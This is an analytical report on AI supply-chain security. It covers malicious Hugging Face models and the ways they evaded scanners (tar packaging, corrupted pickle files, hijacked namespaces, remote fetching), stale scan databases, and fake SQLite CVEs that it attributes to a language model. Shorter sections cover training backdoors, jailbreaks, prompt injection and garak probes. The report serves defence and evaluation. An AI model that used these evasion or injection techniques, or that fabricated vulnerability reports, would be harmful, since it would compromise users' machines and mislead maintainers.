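The scanners probably missed the model because the uploader had packaged it in tar, an old archive format that PyTorch still loads but PickleScan cannot read. Other researchers had already published this evasion method, but Ali and Case know of no earlier attack that used it. In their tests, ModelScan and Fickling also missed an attack packaged this way, but ModelAudit detected it. ModelAudit also detected all nine malicious PyTorch models from the spring scan, including this one. A static scanner could therefore have produced a warning, but Hugging Face does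 not list ModelAudit among its scanners.

The other model, cgruzicka/test-lora-weights, was disguised as LoRA weights, a small add-on that adapts an existing model to a new task. When loaded, it ran commands to identify the user, machine and operating system. It also read the machine's list of accounts and collected environment variables, which often contain access keys. It then sent the results to outside servers over an encrypted connection.

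When ModelShield found the model, it was three days old and had no recorded downloads, and Hugging Face's scanner had already flagged it. It was still online in September 2026, at least four months later, even though Ali and Case had reported it.

All six models that had a full warning from Hugging Face at the time of the scan were still online in September. Twelve of the 41 models had disappeared by then, but Hugging Face had flagged none of them. Hugging Face evidently does not delete every file its scanners flag, so a company can't assume that a model is harmless just because it is still available there.

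By 19 August, Ali and Case had found two more models that they class as real-world malware. One, antarge/minilm-finetuned, was disguised as a small text model and started a command shell on loading. ModelShield found it within an hour of upload, when it already had 126 downloads. Automated systems may account for many of these downloads, since people rarely find an unknown model that quickly. The other, afdafdfsd/aaaadsdf, was disguised as a Llama language model, searched the user's command history for passwords and opened a reverse shell. ModelShield found it after three hours, and Hugging Face disabled access after Ali and Case reported it.

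### Harmful code that arrives later

Some attacks leave little for a file scanner to find because the repository fetches the harmful part from elsewhere. In JFrog's example, Hugging Face marked the model zpbrent/transfo-xl as safe, but that model fetched a malicious one, zpbrent/reuse. A correct warning about zpbrent/reuse would not have helped the user, who had not chosen that model and had no reason to look it up.

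Insights DB now has a threat code, PAIT-TMT-300, for this technique, so a record made today might include a warning. JFrog says that the download filter it sells would have blocked the second model. The filter checks every download, including those a program starts without asking the user.

The repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which fetched its instructions from outside Hugging Face, reached the top of the site's trending list in May 2026. According to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), an advisory from the AI security company HiddenLayer, the repository copied the description of OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter almost word for word. The main change was an instruction to run the script loader.py or the Windows file start.bat.

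The script ran fake training code as a disguise and then fetched a command from a public text-sharing website. On Windows, that command started a chain of downloads ending in a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without an error message.

HiddenLayer does not mention what Hugging Face's scanners reported. A scanner that examined only model files would have missed the attack, because the harmful code was in a script. Even a scan of the script could not have identified the final program, since the attacker could replace the command on the text-sharing site without changing the repository. The version hash and any record attached to it would have stayed the same.

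The repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. All but 10 of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. A company that treats popularity as a sign of safety would have been reassured by numbers the attacker had probably faked.

HiddenLayer then found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, all uploaded by another account on 24 April. Several used the names of well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. They had been available for about 13 days.

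### Files that break after the attack has run

In February 2025 ReversingLabs, a security company, described two Hugging Face repositories whose PyTorch files opened a reverse shell to a fixed address. Hugging Face had not flagged either as unsafe.

The files were damaged, which helped hide them from PickleScan because it checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. The hostile instructions still ran because they came at the start of the pickle data, before the damaged part that made Python stop with an error.

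ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless pickle that wrote a short text file. PickleScan flagged the intact version. After the researchers inserted one faulty byte just before the end, PickleScan reported an error but no dangerous function, while Python still wrote the text file.

The researchers reported the repositories on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken files. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* estimates from screenshots that the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months.

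### Reused names

A record can also become misleading when someone else takes over a model's name. When an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) demonstrated how an attacker could exploit this in *Model Namespace Reuse*. Both work for Palo Alto Networks, which runs Insights DB.

In a demonstration that did not target anyone, researchers looked for models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered although the owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. On each platform, they picked one such model, registered the abandoned account name and uploaded their own model under the original model's name. When they deployed it through the platform's catalogue, it opened a reverse shell to their server. This gave them access to an isolated container on Google's platform and the permissions of the machine running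 the model on Microsoft's. They removed the hostile code after each test.

Companies are least likely to notice that an attacker has replaced a model if the original owner transferred it to another account before deleting their own. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new owner, so existing programs keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same programs download the attacker's model. Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of public code repositories that referred to names anyone could claim.

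An Insights DB record belongs to one version hash, so a Safe record for the original model would still be correct for that file but would not describe the replacement. A person who searched only by name could easily apply it to the wrong one. Saraf and Balassiano recommend that programs request a specific version hash. The attacker's repository would not contain that version, so the download should fail instead of delivering the new file. They also suggest keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage. They notified Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models whose owners have gone and blocks their deployment.

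An intruder inside Hugging Face could in principle replace a model without taking over its name. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face stated in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. The disclosure does not mention scan results.

### Would a warning have come in time?

The table lists the cases in which someone uploaded a harmful file to the hub for others to find. A dash means the finder's account does not include that detail.

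| Model | Uploaded | Found | Warning on the hub | Downloads when found | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lqc_model | 27 March 2026 | Ali and Case, after 3 days | None | 108 | Within two days |
| test-lora-weights | Spring 2026 | Ali and Case, after 3 days | Yes | 0 | Still online in September 2026 |
| minilm-finetuned | By August 2026 | Ali and Case, within an hour | — | 126 | — |
| aaaadsdf | By August 2026 | Ali and Case, after 3 hours | — | — | After their report |
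| privacy-filter | Probably 6 or 7 May 2026 | HiddenLayer, 7 May 2026 | — | About 244,000, probably inflated | By 8 May 2026 |
| Six related repositories | 24 April 2026 | HiddenLayer, after about 13 days | — | — | — |
| Two models with broken files | Probably by May 2024 | ReversingLabs, by January 2025 | None | — | Under 24 hours after the report |
| transfo-xl | — | JFrog, by March 2025 | None (marked safe) | — | — |

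The hub's verdict is known for five models, and only test-lora-weights had a warning. These cases can't be used to estimate how often warnings fail, because ReversingLabs and JFrog both sell scanners and had a reason to publish cases that other scanners had missed. Ali and Case's two spring models are less subject to this selection bias, since they came from a large scan of models uploaded in a set period, but two is a very small sample.

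The delays suggest that waiting before using a new model would help somewhat. A company that waited a week would have avoided lqc_model, which was online for about five days, and privacy-filter, which Hugging Face removed by the day after HiddenLayer found it. A week would not have been enough to avoid the six related repositories or the models that ReversingLabs found. Waiting works only if someone else examines and reports the model in the meantime. A detection by ModelShield does not itself put a warning on the hub.

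### Telling attacks from demonstrations

Most of the researchers' demonstrations among the 41 spring models are easy to recognise by their names, but a model with an ordinary name is not necessarily a real attack. The hidden code in mathiasthemaster/tabular-playground, for example, only runs a command that creates an empty file. Download counts do not separate demonstrations from real attacks either. The most downloaded of the 41 was vellaveto/joblib-scanner-bypass-poc, whose name marks it as a proof of concept.

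A model's code is better evidence of intent, but it isn't always conclusive. The models that ReversingLabs found contained working reverse shells, but the uploader had compressed them in a format that PyTorch's normal loading command cannot open, so a typical victim would have got an error message instead of an infection. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a new technique than an attack.

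Even the two spring models that Ali and Case call real-world malware have "test" in the account or model name, so their owners may have been security testers. But both models were disguised as something useful and connected to outside servers. Whatever the owner intended, a company that loaded one would have lost control of a machine or exposed its data.

Privacy-filter is the clearest attack of the group. Its final program tried to switch off Windows security features and checked whether an analyst was observing it. Hundreds of apparently fake accounts promoted privacy-filter. One of its servers had also distributed a program linked to an earlier campaign against users of npm, a site for sharing JavaScript code, and HiddenLayer thinks the two campaigns may be related.

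### Attacks that nobody reported

Case reports cannot show how common attacks are. For example, HiddenLayer found seven repositories with the same kind of script but did not report how many it had examined, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

The number of victims is also unknown. It can't be worked out from download counts, because some downloads come from automated systems or from attackers inflating their own figures, and a person who downloads a file may never load it. None of those who found the attacks names a company that suffered a loss.

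The largest gap in the data is the number of undiscovered attacks. No table can list an upload date, download count or removal time for them, and they may differ from the known cases because they are better hidden. The models that ReversingLabs reported in January 2025 had probably gone undetected for most of 2024.

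## How the databases are maintained and corrected

Some of the malicious models in those cases were online for months before anyone recognised them. A database can warn about such a model only if somebody rescans its files once the attack is known. Protect AI's *AI Supply Chain Security Insights*, the front page of Insights DB in December 2024, included a promise to scan AI assets "regularly for new threats as they're discovered". The scan dates on individual records give some idea of how often the scanner rechecks older files.

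### Scan dates in Insights DB

The sample is small: 14 records from 11 repositories, as they stood between 13 August and 1 September 2026. Four records have Unsafe findings: Palo Alto Networks' *ygaci / debugging*, the test repository *ScanMe/Models* and two versions of *yoloe*. Three have Suspicious findings: *Gege24 / ScoreVision* and two versions of *fiojanea / Esan_testi*. The other seven list no threats: *test_123123*, *niobures / M3*, *Orcdad / n15g*, *modungphuc8732 / LSm9T6VOKAlW9R2*, *circlestone-labs / Anima* and two versions of *cdkkkk / setup*.

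| Record | Last scan | Date of the copy | Age of the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ygaci / debugging | 19 October 2024 | 23 August 2026 | 673 days |
| ScanMe / Models | 12 November 2024 | 13 August 2026 | 639 days |
| jameslahm / yoloe, two versions | 11 March 2025 | 13 August 2026 | 520 days |
| haihp02 / test_123123 | 15 May 2025 | 22 August 2026 | 464 days |
| niobures / M3 | 18 June 2025 | 13 August 2026 | 421 days |
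| Orcdad / n15g | 30 July 2025 | 13 August 2026 | 379 days |
| modungphuc8732 / LSm9T6VOKAlW9R2 | 26 November 2025 | 1 September 2026 | 279 days |
| Gege24 / ScoreVision | 19 December 2025 | 13 August 2026 | 237 days |
| circlestone-labs / Anima | 15 April 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 125 days |
| fiojanea / Esan_testi, earlier version | 6 June 2026 | 21 August 2026 | 76 days |
| fiojanea / Esan_testi, later version | 5 July 2026 | 21 August 2026 | 47 days |
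| cdkkkk / setup, earlier scan | 16 July 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 35 days |
| cdkkkk / setup, later scan | 9 August 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 11 days |

Half of the 14 scans were more than a year old. The sample is small and not random, so it cannot be used to estimate the average scan age across millions of records. It shows that the scanner was still running in August 2026 but had not rescanned several older versions for a long time.

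This is probably because the scanner examines each new version once and seldom rescans it. When the later version of Esan_testi was scanned in July, the earlier version's record kept its June date. ScanMe/Models also fits this explanation, since the two copies that share a scan date are from May 2025 and August 2026. The date therefore did not change for at least 15 months, even though the repository is a public test case for scanners.

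The response time is another sign that users mostly see stored results. In the 30 days before 1 April 2025, Protect AI answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face, with a response time of 7.94 milliseconds. That is too short to scan a model file of many megabytes, so Hugging Face must have been retrieving existing verdicts.

Even the printed date may not be exact. Protect AI's records for *C10X / g*, which is rated Safe, and ScanMe/Models both list a scan time of 7:00 PM on 12 November 2024. Because the repositories are unrelated and the time is exactly on the hour, Protect AI may have stamped a whole batch of results at once. The scans could then be somewhat older than the records indicate.

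### When an old scan still holds

Age alone does not make a finding wrong, because any change to the files that a record covers creates a new version. If a file in ygaci/debugging ran code on loading in October 2024, the same file still does so today.

A Safe verdict is more fragile, because it depends on what the scanner could detect at the time of the scan. It still holds if the company uses the same version, the model does not fetch anything from elsewhere, and the scanner already had rules for the format and the attack. The last condition is the most likely to fail as a record ages.

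Between October 2024 and April 2025, Protect AI added the llamafile code and three others, and its scanner began to unpack nested archives. By October 2025, Palo Alto Networks (2025) was advertising more than 25 threat patterns and over 20 model formats. A July 2026 product page lists more than 35 formats, but that figure is for the company's paid service, and the free database may cover fewer.

A llamafile marked Safe in October 2024 may therefore have passed a scanner that had no rule for llamafiles. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the public record omits the scanner's version. They can only compare the scan date with the vendor's announcements, and the April 2025 announcement covers about six months of changes without dating each one.

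If a new scan used rules that raised the scanner's recall from 56% to 94%, the two rates measured for PickleScan, the chance that an unflagged model is malicious would fall by a factor of about seven, but the Safe label would look the same as before.

Unsafe verdicts can also go out of date, because vendors revise rules that raise false alarms. The milder rating of later yoloe versions may be an example. If a company badly wants a model that has an old warning, it is worth checking the model with a current scanner before rejecting it.

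The knowledge base slightly obscures this problem. In its advice on malicious pickle files, Palo Alto Networks suggests sending the model's creator a link to the record, which it describes as "our most up to date findings". The record may be the newest the database has, but it can still be nearly two years old.

### The AI Risk Database since 2023

MITRE publishes even less information for judging how well the AI Risk Database is maintained. In August 2026 the front page still described the database as "continuously updated with the latest models". The most popular risk report below that description was about Falcon-40b-instruct, a language model from 2023. None of the five reports on the page had a date.

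A popular report could stay on MITRE's front page for years, so an old one at the top does not prove neglect. The reporters' names are more informative, because none of the reports on the page in 2026 clearly came from an outside user. The Falcon report came from an account called drhyrum, probably that of Hyrum Anderson, who co-created the database at Robust Intelligence and hoped it would become "VirusTotal for AI", as OODA Loop quoted him in 2023. The other four reports came from Indiana University, which was a partner in the project and whose lab had received a gift from Robust Intelligence, according to its Kelley School of Business.

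The legal text is also old. In February 2026, MITRE's site still carried Robust Intelligence's *Privacy Policy* (2023), dated 19 April 2023. The policy predates the partnership with MITRE, which began that August. It lists Robust Intelligence as the operator and gives the database's original address, airisk.io.

These signs suggest that the database has changed little since 2023, but they are not conclusive. The software's change history on GitHub would show whether anyone maintains the code, and the newest scan records would show whether anyone still adds models. A simpler check is to search the database for several well-known models released in the past few months. If none of them appears, the database is no use for current choices.

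AVID, a database of failures in general-purpose AI systems, is more open about the age of its records. Its *Database* page has a notice that records from before 2025 should be treated as legacy entries, because the editors worked to a broader scope then. Palo Alto Networks and MITRE could add a similar notice to old scan records with very little effort.

### Disputes and bounties

Users can dispute an Insights DB verdict, but Palo Alto Networks' instructions do not specify what evidence to send, who decides, how long a decision takes or whether the user can appeal. People who report a new threat, by contrast, can earn a bounty.

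This difference makes missed attacks more rewarding to report than false alarms. A model owner who disputes a false warning has to prove that the code is harmless, and earns only a corrected label. If reporters respond to payment, the vendor will learn of missed attacks faster than false alarms.

The bounty programme has improved detection. Protect AI opened a category for flaws in model files in October 2024 and received over 200 reports by April 2025, about eight a week. One report from huntr described CVE-2025-1550, the Keras flaw, and Protect AI says its scanner was warning Hugging Face users about affected models before the flaw became public. But a new rule can change an existing record only if the scanner rescans that version of the model, and the sample suggests that this may not happen for a year or more.

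Model owners may not know where to send a complaint. In *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, somebody from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, asked how to contest the Unsafe label on several of the centre's repositories, including a model that estimates the severity of software vulnerabilities. The only answer came from another user, who said they knew little about the procedure and pointed to the guide to pickle scanning, which gives a general email address. The answer included no form, case number or expected response time.

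CIRCL handles security reports professionally, so a small research group would probably find the correction process at least as difficult. Because Hugging Face combines results from several scanners, a model owner also has to find out which vendor to contact.

No figures are available for how long corrections take. Hugging Face removed some malicious models within a day or two of a report, but removing a file that steals passwords is more urgent than correcting a label, so those cases are a poor guide to correction times. A company that depends on a wrongly flagged model should not plan a project around an expected correction date.

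### Owners and funding

Palo Alto Networks integrated Protect AI's products into Prisma AIRS within two and a half months of completing the purchase, Protect AI's founder said on a Palo Alto Networks podcast. Every free record now carries an advertisement for Prisma AIRS.

A large advantage of commercial ownership is that sales pay for scanning millions of files, which no government or charity has offered to do. The vendor also has a reputation to protect, since anyone can look up its verdict on a model that later turns out to be malicious. But the evidence behind each finding, which is useful to the public, also makes the paid service worth buying, and Palo Alto Networks reserves it for customers. Vendors may also have an incentive to issue frequent warnings, which could increase demand for their scanners, although a vendor that advertises fewer false alarms, such as JFrog, has the opposite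 incentive.

The greater risk for users is that an owner could keep improving its paid scanner but quietly stop updating the free records while leaving them online. Each page would still show a verdict, and users could tell only from the scan dates that the records were no longer being updated. The newest scan date is therefore a better sign of whether a database is being maintained than the number of models in it.

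Public ownership does not guarantee upkeep either. The NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, fell behind in February 2024 when the contract for its analysts lapsed. The US Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the lapse partly to a larger company's purchase of NIST's contractor in January 2021. The purchase made the contractor ineligible for a renewal reserved for small businesses. NIST managers knew this by July 2022 but had no new contract until May 2024 and no fully trained team until that November.

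At the same time, the NVD ran short of money. The cybersecurity agency CISA contributed nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year, about half of the NVD's funding, but did not renew its support the next year. NIST publicly promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That required processing about 6,200 entries a month, but its analysts have never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025.

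The delays also affected vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting. The inspectors examined 226 of these and judged NIST's analysis late for 34%. They allowed only one weekday for analysis, which is a strict standard, but federal agencies have just two weeks to repair such flaws.

CISA had begun to analyse vulnerabilities itself in May 2024, and the inspectors counted at least 21,000 cases in which the two agencies did the same work, which cost NIST about $200,000. In *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management*, Beardsley (2026), who used to lead a section of CISA's vulnerability response, sees some value in this overlap because CISA had a funding scare of its own and a second programme protects against the failure of the first. Companies that look up models have a similar reason not to rely on one vendor's database, even if two vendors scan the same files.

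Unlike Insights DB, the NVD has the safeguard of government inspection. Inspectors could read its contracts, interview its analysts and publish a critical report. NIST agreed to all six of their recommendations. Outsiders can only infer the condition of Insights DB from dates on web pages.

### Fabricated entries in the CVE list

In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published a series of advisories about serious software flaws, many of them in SQLite, a database program built into many other programs. The flaws received CVE numbers and entered the NVD, some with critical severity scores.

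Berger (2026) reported in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* on 30 July that JFrog's researchers had examined six of the SQLite entries and found no real flaw in any. They compared the advisories with SQLite's source code, built the affected versions in isolated containers, and ran the supplied attack commands with a tool that detects memory errors. One advisory blamed a function that did not exist in the version it named. Another cited line 3,555 of a file with 2,706 lines. A third described a repair in a file that had not changed between the two releases. None of the commands caused a crash, and some were invalid.

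A wider audit of 55 advisories from the same account concluded that 54 were completely fabricated and that one described a real bug with unverified details. The evidence that the flaws are false is strong for the six SQLite entries, because anyone can check the code. Berger attributes the fabrications to a language model, but the evidence for this is weaker because it rests largely on GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated.

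The entries spread because each organisation relied on an earlier one. Berger writes that MITRE's public form does not verify a submitter's identity and that no later step requires anyone to reproduce the flaw. Coopersmith (2026) calls this an "honor system" in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*. The organisations that assign CVE numbers to flaws in other people's software often lack the money or equipment to test a report, so they trust the submitter. Red Hat gave one of the false flaws the maximum severity of 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6, which is still high.

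Berger argues that NIST's analysts served as a safeguard until February 2024, but this may overstate how much they could catch. According to the inspectors, the analysts work only from public information, so even a careful one could have scored a plausible advisory without noticing that the code did not exist. When the inspectors had pairs of their own specialists score 69 vulnerabilities, the two ratings were identical for only eight. That result exaggerates the practical disagreement, because ratings that differ in one component can still lead to similar scores. Even so, a precise score such as 9.8 does not mean that anyone has verified the flaw.

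Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, could have identified the fake entries in minutes, but he states in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE never contacted the developers. He learned of the entries from outside analysts on 29 July, and complained that MITRE accepts submissions from anybody but demands proof before it removes one. Public pressure still worked quickly. According to Coopersmith, MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, two days after Hipp's first message. If so, it also withdrew the entry that described a real bug.

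A scan record is harder to fabricate than a CVE entry because it concerns a specific file that anyone can download and rescan, so even a false warning refers to a real file. The weak point in a model database is the reports people write. SQLite's developers complain that hackers are rewarded for the number and severity of the CVEs they file, and a bounty programme creates a similar incentive by paying for reports. Fabricated reports could waste the time of huntr's reviewers. One that got past them might do more damage than a single false CVE, because Protect AI turns reports into rules, and a bad rule could flag thousands of harmless models.

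Errors in either kind of database can do more harm when software processes the entries automatically. Berger warns that an AI agent given a false CVE may search for the missing function and then write a fix for code that was never faulty. Similarly, a company's download filter could block a safe model because of a mistaken verdict, without anyone reading the reason.

### Reforming the NVD, and what model databases could copy

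Weeks after the SQLite case, NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* lists seven topics, including how to set priorities, how to distribute data and what the database should become. NIST also asked whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are adequate, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). TechInformed reports that it asked which tasks AI can take over, which still need human review and how outsiders could audit the results. Comments closed on 13 October 2026.

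NIST is building an AI tool, V-etalon, to help analyse entries. It could reduce the backlog, but it would have stopped the SQLite fabrications only if it also checked the source code. The inspectors tried an AI model on their scoring test and found it about as inconsistent as their specialists.

Some of the replies ask for deeper changes. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, written by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek on behalf of two non-profit groups, proposes four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system, of which the NVD is one part. The three had published a 25-year plan for the programme, *CVE at a Crossroads* (2025), before NIST asked. IT Brief New Zealand quotes an industry commentator, Swarnam, who expects software to replace people as the main reader of the NVD, and therefore wants each piece of data labelled with its origin and changes sent to users' systems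 automatically. Just Security's *NIST Can’t Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* treats the database as a public good that the United States underfunds, a problem that better software alone cannot solve.

Model databases could adopt several of the NVD's practices without waiting for reform. Since April 2026, NIST has labelled entries that it does not plan to analyse soon, and it marks entries that changed after its analysts had finished as "Modified After Enrichment". Insights DB could similarly mark a Safe record as "scanned before current rules". NIST also accepts requests to reanalyse an entry, although it promises to act only as resources allow. Model databases could add a button to request a new scan of a model, and these requests would be easier to fulfil because a program does the work.

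MITRE keeps the CVE list in a public GitHub repository, so Coopersmith could link to the exact change that rejected the SQLite batch. If Palo Alto Networks published a similar history, readers could see when a model's verdict changed and whether the cause was a new file, a new rule or a successful dispute. Companies that had blocked or approved the model could then revisit their decisions.

Asking the supplier before publication might have stopped the SQLite entries, but it is less practical for millions of model files, and a hostile uploader would deny any wrongdoing. A database could still notify the owner automatically when it flags a popular model and show any reply beside the warning. This would have given CIRCL a place to respond.

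Scanning needs mainly computing power, so the NVD's backlog, which comes from a shortage of human analysts, is the least relevant comparison. Guardian covered 1.41 million repositories in about half a year, or nearly 8,000 a day. Rescanning everything after each new rule would be slow at that rate, but most rules concern one format. The November 2026 scan of Hugging Face found 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, so rescanning them for a new GGUF rule would take about a month at Guardian's old pace, assuming they have a typical number of versions. A vendor that rescanned the most downloaded models first could update the verdicts companies actually use much sooner.

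## Risks that lie outside the model file

Even a database that rescanned every model file after each new detection rule would miss some of the ways a model can harm a company. A script distributed with the weights can contain hostile code, and the library that loads the model can have flaws. Training can plant a hidden behaviour in the weights, and a language model with a clean file may still give harmful answers to some prompts. If a provider offers its model only as an online service, customers have no file to scan.

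### Code that comes with the model

Software libraries such as Hugging Face's transformers contain code for common model designs. A developer who invents a new design has to supply the code for it, usually as Python files in the same repository as the weights. DeepSeek-R1, for example, comes with a file named configuration_deepseek.py. The library runs such files only if the user loads the model with the setting trust_remote_code=True. The code then has the same access to the machine as any other program the user starts. An attacker can add a few malicious lines to one of these files without hiding anything in the weights, which can be in safetensors format and pass every scan.

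*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this arrangement is on five model hubs. The study counted repositories that had Hugging Face's custom_code tag or a Python file with a name that loaders look for. One of those names, \_\_init\_\_.py, is common in ordinary Python projects, so the count probably includes some models that load without the extra code.

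The repositories contained 128,487 Python files. The researchers traced which functions a loader could reach from its starting files, and kept the 67,009 files that might run during loading. They then scanned these for insecure code with Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL. The last three columns give the share of custom-code repositories that each tool flagged.

| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL |
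|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% | None |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% | None |

These percentages don't measure how often attacks occur. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were assert statements, which are routine checks in Python, and 98% of CodeQL's were a single warning about how code compares secret values. Semgrep's findings are more serious, since they include 494 uses of eval, a function that runs text as program code. The programs' results also differ too much to support a ranking of the hubs. Bandit flagged seven times as many OpenCSG repositories as Semgrep did, but on ModelScope Semgrep flagged more than twice as many as Bandit.

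In the Hugging Face code, Bandit flagged 3,803 places that download something from the hub without specifying a fixed version, which is one of its less common warnings. A company that relies on a scan record could approve such a repository and later receive a different file through it.

Siddiq and colleagues also looked for malware with YARA, a program that compares files with known patterns. It found matches in 7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 83% of those matches were to the pattern for a 3D-graphics file format. ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit found nothing in the code that runs when a model is loaded. The last three are built to inspect model files, not Python scripts, so their results do not show that the code is safe. The study found a great deal of code that file scanners do not assess, but little sign that attackers had used it. The researchers did not test Guardian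 or JFrog's scanner.

The five hubs do little to contain custom code. As of October 2025, only Hugging Face had documented automatic scanning, and none of the five ran custom code in full isolation. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution before publishing it, which is practical for its 16 repositories but would not be for a hub with two million. PyTorch Hub asks users to confirm that they trust a repository.

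Users may not understand what they are agreeing to. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions of these settings and found that some developers thought trust_remote_code only let the library read a model's metadata, while others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the model.

### Vulnerable and compromised libraries

A flaw in the software that loads or serves models can affect every model a company runs, but it won't appear in any model's scan record. Recent examples include a flaw in the image-generation program InvokeAI that let a model file run code, and two in BentoML, which companies use to serve models. Four others in the scanner PickleScan let attackers crash or evade it. All seven have CVE numbers, so a company that knows which software versions it has installed can look them up.

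A CVE search is less useful when an attacker replaces the library itself. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how this happened to Ultralytics, the library behind many YOLO models. Attackers published versions of the package that installed hidden cryptocurrency miners. Developers noticed that the package did not match its source code and worked out what had happened in a GitHub thread with more than 150 interactions. A company that had correctly found a YOLO model file clean would still have installed the miner along with the library.

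The same study suggests that library problems are common. The researchers collected 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub, and a language model they trained for the purpose classified 312,868 of them as related to security. They tested that classifier on only 100 posts, so the total is rough. They also sorted 753 of the posts by hand. Incompatible dependencies and unsafe deserialization were among the most frequent problems. Developers seldom had a fix for problems in the models and data themselves.

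### Behaviour planted by training

An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data can teach the model to respond to a trigger. For example, an image classifier might label pictures correctly unless they contain a small yellow square, in which case it gives the label the attacker chose.

Insights DB's backdoor codes cover changes to the model's calculation, such as an added operation, which a scanner can detect. A model with a trained backdoor performs the same operations as a clean one and differs only in its weights, which don't look unusual. Tools such as ModelShield would not detect the backdoor, because the model can give a wrong answer without making an unusual request to the operating system. Ordinary accuracy tests will miss it unless they include the trigger.

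The evidence on how serious this is comes from analysis, not counts of affected models. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) examined each component of a generative AI system and identified 31 classes of vulnerability in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They judge that the classes involving training data present the greatest overall risk, because a weakness learned in training can persist in every later use of the model. Many of the 31 can only be partly repaired. The ranking gives companies a reason to ask suppliers where their training data came from, but it does not measure how likely a given model is to contain a backdoor.

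### Jailbreaks and online services

A jailbreak uses the wording of a prompt, such as a role-play or an encoded request, and requires no tampering with the model. In a related attack, prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. The damage depends on what the application lets the model do, so the same model may be a minor risk in a drafting tool and a serious one in an agent that can send email.

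Online services are also harder to identify than downloaded models. A company can record the hash of a model it downloads, but a provider can change an online service without the customer installing anything. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted AI developers, who said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location. Yet most of the 12 reporting systems that the paper compares ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text field. Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products, so a customer who finds a report about "Claude" may be unable to tell whether it applies to the product they use.

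### The AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the US non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, records how models and AI products behave rather than what their files contain. Its entries are either reports, which describe one occurrence with evidence, or vulnerabilities, which describe a recurring type of failure. By the end of 2023 it listed 40 vulnerabilities, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

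AVID's taxonomy divides failures into security, ethics and performance. Auditors can sort entries by effect, and developers can sort them by the development stage where the problem arises. Since a rebuild in 2026, users have also been able to apply other classifications, including MITRE ATLAS and the severity scores that security teams use for software flaws. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* announced 277 new reports with the rebuild but no new vulnerabilities, because specialists have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

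Each report has one of four types, in order of increasing quantitative evidence:

| Type | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Issue | One sample or a handful |
| Advisory | A qualitative assessment of several incidents |
| Measurement | A test with data and a metric |
| Detection | A measurement that crosses a critical threshold or passes a statistical test |

The total is a poor measure of how many separate problems AVID has recorded. Of the first 251 reports on its 2026 list, 93 describe software flaws that already had CVE numbers, including 34 about the agent software OpenClaw. Another 88 each cover one test of the same model, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. Jailbreaks and prompt injections account for 66, and the remaining four cover problems such as exposed databases.

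All 88 Kimi reports are measurements rather than detections, so their number reflects how thoroughly somebody tested Kimi, not how often it failed. A company that compared models by counting reports would penalise the one with the most tests.

The 2026 list includes tests of Mistral and OpenAI models dated 10 March. Majumdar planned a new release every week or two, and readers can check the list's dates to see whether the editors have kept to that schedule.

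### Two collections of adversarial tests

The Kimi tests come from garak, an open-source program that sends prepared prompts to a model and automatically checks whether each answer is a failure. Each group of prompts is called a probe. One probe hides a request in Morse code, and another checks whether the model recommends Python packages that do not exist.

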